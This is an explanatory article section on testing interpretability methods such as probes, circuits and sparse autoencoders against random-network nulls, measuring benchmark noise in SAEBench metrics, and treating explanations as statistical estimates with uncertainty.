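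A check that covers many layers or latents needs more draws. Méloux and colleagues took a completely random version of the language model BERT and correlated the principal components of each layer with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. Some correlations passed the 5% threshold even though the network had learned nothing, because about one in 20 tests passes by chance when there is no real effect.

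A Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the 12 layers of BERT's base version, the threshold becomes 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, and a p-value that low requires at least 239 random networks. Using each network's highest score across all 12 layers as the only statistic, for the trained network and the random ones, leaves a single test, so 19 random networks are enough to reach 0.05.

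*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that such tests need not take much compute, because many methods don't require retraining and some nulls take a single forward pass or less. That is true for randomizing one block before running a probe, but a sparse autoencoder has to be trained again for each random network. At about 70 hours per condition for the largest Pythia model, 19 random versions would take about 1,330 hours, or 55 days, on one GPU. It is more realistic to run the full test on a small model and only a few random versions on the large one.

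The number of draws matters less when the aim is to show that a score is uninformative. One untrained network with a mean AUROC of 0.85 is enough to show that a network can reach 0.85 without learning.

### Checking the score itself

A null model can't help much if the score is too noisy to reveal a difference. SAEBench, a widely used suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes the RAVEL and sparse-probing tests that Korznikov and colleagues applied to their frozen baselines. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin audited six SAEBench measures, starting with how much a score changes when the benchmark is rerun on the same autoencoder with a new random seed.

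Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, such as examples in which every doctor is male, then switches off the latents linked to gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one probe per class, switches off the latents that matter most to one probe, and compares that probe's drop in accuracy with the drop in the others.

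Chanin ran each measure five times on a public autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. He then calculated the smallest difference between two single runs that would be significant at the 5% level:

smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

Here s is the standard deviation over the five runs. The factor √2 is needed because both scores are noisy, and 2.776 comes from the t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating s from only five runs.

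| Measure | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
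| TPP, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The smallest reliable difference between TPP scores is nearly as large as the score itself. Probing on 113 datasets gives much steadier results than probing on 5, which suggests that adding datasets is a simple way to make a measure less noisy.

These thresholds cover only the noise in the benchmark, and retraining the autoencoder can add much more. Across three seeds in the frozen-baseline experiments, the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder's RAVEL score had a standard deviation of 0.049, about 50 times the figure in the audit. The comparison is rough because the autoencoders differ, but most of that variation probably comes from training.

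Chanin also tested whether the measures can distinguish between autoencoders. He trained four Matryoshka autoencoders with different numbers of nested levels, three times each. The differences between the four designs clearly exceeded the noise on only 7 of 34 metrics, four of which measured reconstruction. On several others, including ordinary sparse probing with one latent, a different design scored best with each of the three training seeds, so the winner of a single run would be a matter of chance.

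He also tracked scores during training. When the benchmark switched off 500 latents, SCR and TPP got worse as training continued. A score like this can differ greatly between a trained dictionary and a random one and still be better for the random one. The researcher should therefore decide which direction counts as better before looking at the results.

### Adding a positive control

A positive control, the opposite of a null model, shows how a score behaves when the property is certainly present. Chanin built one using artificial data with 16,384 known features. It is a perfect autoencoder whose decoder directions are the 4,096 most frequent features and whose encoder returns their exact activations. He compared it with 35 autoencoders trained on the same data.

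With 10 latents switched off, the perfect autoencoder scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP scores were almost uncorrelated with how closely the trained dictionaries matched the true features. Sparse probing tracked the match better, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.70 on one-latent tests of concepts the dictionary should cover. With 16 latents, though, probing could hide large differences in quality, because almost every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99 on tests of single features while their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

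Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP. The evidence against them seems strong, since both fail on real as well as artificial activations. His support for sparse probing is more tentative. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, and he ran the training experiments on only one model, Gemma-2-2B. He couldn't test auto-interpretability or RAVEL on artificial data because both need real language.

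### Reporting the gap

The checklist in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends comparing a new architecture with the three frozen baselines and reading the gap on each measure separately, not as one pass or fail. This is sensible because the baselines can do well on one measure and badly on another. The checklist doesn't specify how large a gap should be. Chanin's thresholds for the smallest reliable difference can help, though a threshold from one autoencoder is only a rough guide to another. On one-latent probing, the threshold is 0.035. The frozen decoder trailed the trained BatchTopK autoencoder by 0.029, which is below the threshold, and the soft-frozen decoder trailed by 0.062, which is above it.

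The baseline also affects how large an improvement looks. On one-latent probing, guessing scores 0.5, the frozen encoder scored 0.638, and the trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.721. The trained autoencoder closed 44% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score (0.221 of 0.5), but 23% of the gap between the frozen encoder and a perfect score (0.083 of 0.362). Only the second percentage shows how much the score improved from training the encoder.

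The checklist tests only the autoencoder's training. A new architecture could beat all three baselines and still produce equally readable latents on an untrained transformer, so a claim about what the transformer learned also requires a comparison with an untrained one.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes the broader change of treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A pollster who estimates a party's support from 1,000 voters reports a margin of error. A probe, a circuit or a causal alignment also comes from a limited sample of inputs and a series of choices, but researchers often report it as though it were exact.

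In this framework, a researcher first specifies which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. Each candidate explanation e then has an average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts)

The method should find the candidate with the lowest L. For circuits, a question might be what the network outputs with everything outside the circuit switched off, and D might be the KL divergence. Interchange-intervention accuracy is 1 − L when the questions are interchange interventions and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

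The framework separates four problems that are easy to confuse. The estimate may be noisy because the sample is small. Even the best allowed explanation may fit badly. Several explanations may fit equally well. Finally, the measured quantity may not match the claim, as when a researcher measures how well a probe reads sentiment and then claims that the network computes sentiment. Random networks help most with this last problem. More data reduces the noise in the estimate, but it doesn't help when several explanations fit equally well.

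Méloux and colleagues use a small system to show that different explanations can fit equally well. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A gives the right output for every input, and so does a circuit containing only B. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't help choose between them, because each has one node. Interventions show what both circuits miss. If X is 0 and someone sets A to 1, the system outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the result of every intervention correctly.

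When the evidence can't separate the candidates, the researcher should report all of them. Méloux and colleagues consider this compatible with the view that a network implements one true algorithm, since finding that algorithm requires evidence that singles it out. They also answer the objection that better methods would solve these problems without statistics, arguing that many proposed improvements, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are already statistical remedies.

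The proposal is demanding for exploratory work, where a researcher is still looking for something worth testing, and the paper exempts such work. The paper also doesn't require everyone to write out the formula. Researchers should state which nulls they used, how uncertain the result is and how far the claim extends, which seems reasonable for any claim about what a network has learned.

### When the real network doesn't beat the random ones

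If a score fails the check, it is not evidence of learning, at least in that setting. Suppose 90% of a trained network's latents score above 0.8, and so do 88% of a random network's. If a latent is equally likely to come from either network, seeing it score above 0.8 raises the probability that it came from the trained one from 50% to 90/(90 + 88), or about 50.6%.

This reasoning requires a close match, not just a nonsignificant difference. For example, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues trained sentiment probes on every layer of BERT with 1,000 reviews and compared them with probes on 100 randomly reinitialized versions. The probes on every trained layer were clearly more accurate than guessing, but none were significantly more accurate than the probes on the random networks. The advantage grew in later layers, so a larger experiment might find a real difference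 there. For now, high probe accuracy on this task doesn't show that BERT learned about sentiment.

A failed check doesn't show that the explanations are meaningless. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained transformers, and an average score hid some latents in their trained network, such as one for house numbers. In a part-of-speech experiment, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, but Méloux and colleagues warn that the other layers may still contain grammatical information, much of which is already available in the token embeddings.

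If a dictionary tied with its null on every measure that should detect learning, and those measures had passed positive controls, the simplest explanation would be that the dictionary had captured little of what the network learned.

### When the real network does beat them

Passing the check shows that the score depends on training, provided that the null differs from the trained network only in what training did. That condition fails if the two networks' weights are mismatched in scale or if researchers tuned the method more carefully on the trained network. A random network can also pass by chance. At a 5% threshold, about one in 20 would pass if someone analysed it in place of the trained network, although *The Dead Salmons* paper claims that testing against fully reinitialized networks leaves no false discoveries of this kind.

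A score that depends on training may still not support the researcher's claim. It could rise because the network learned which words are common, even if the claim is about grammar. If the randomized network keeps the trained embeddings, a pass shows that the trained layers matter, but not which ones. Reinitializing one block at a time would help identify them.

Passing a randomization check doesn't show that an explanation is correct. In the system with two copying nodes, the circuit containing only A would easily outscore circuits from random networks because it gives the right output for every input, but it would still be wrong about what happens when someone changes B. To test whether an explanation is correct, one has to derive predictions that a rival explanation would not share, and then intervene on the network to see which predictions hold.

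### Is a random network too weak a null?

One could object that a random network can't do the task, so beating it proves almost nothing. A circuit for the indirect-object task should work better in a network that can name the right person than in one that outputs nonsense. *The Dead Salmons* paper itself describes correcting for random networks as a low bar.

A randomized network is a weak baseline, so passing the check is little evidence for a method. Failing it is more damaging, because if a method finds an equally convincing explanation in a network that can't do the task, the explanation can't be evidence of how a network does it. This is why perfect causal alignments on untrained Pythia models were such a serious result.

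A method that passes should then be tested against a harder null, such as a partially trained checkpoint, which is one of the options the paper lists. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model begins to do the indirect-object task around training step 3,000, so a checkpoint from shortly before then has learned a good deal about English but cannot yet do the task. If a method finds the task's mechanism, it should find it in the final network but not in that checkpoint.

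Another option is a control that can do the task without the learned structure in question. For example, transformers with trained embeddings but random layers can solve modular addition perfectly. They are a good null for the claim that training shaped the layers' algorithm, because they perform the task as well as a fully trained model.

When the real network does no better than a harder null, such as a partly trained checkpoint, the result needs more careful interpretation. If a latent's score is the same at step 2,000 and at the end of training, the network may have learned the relevant structure by step 2,000. Comparing both scores with the score at step 0 would show whether the structure was there before training.
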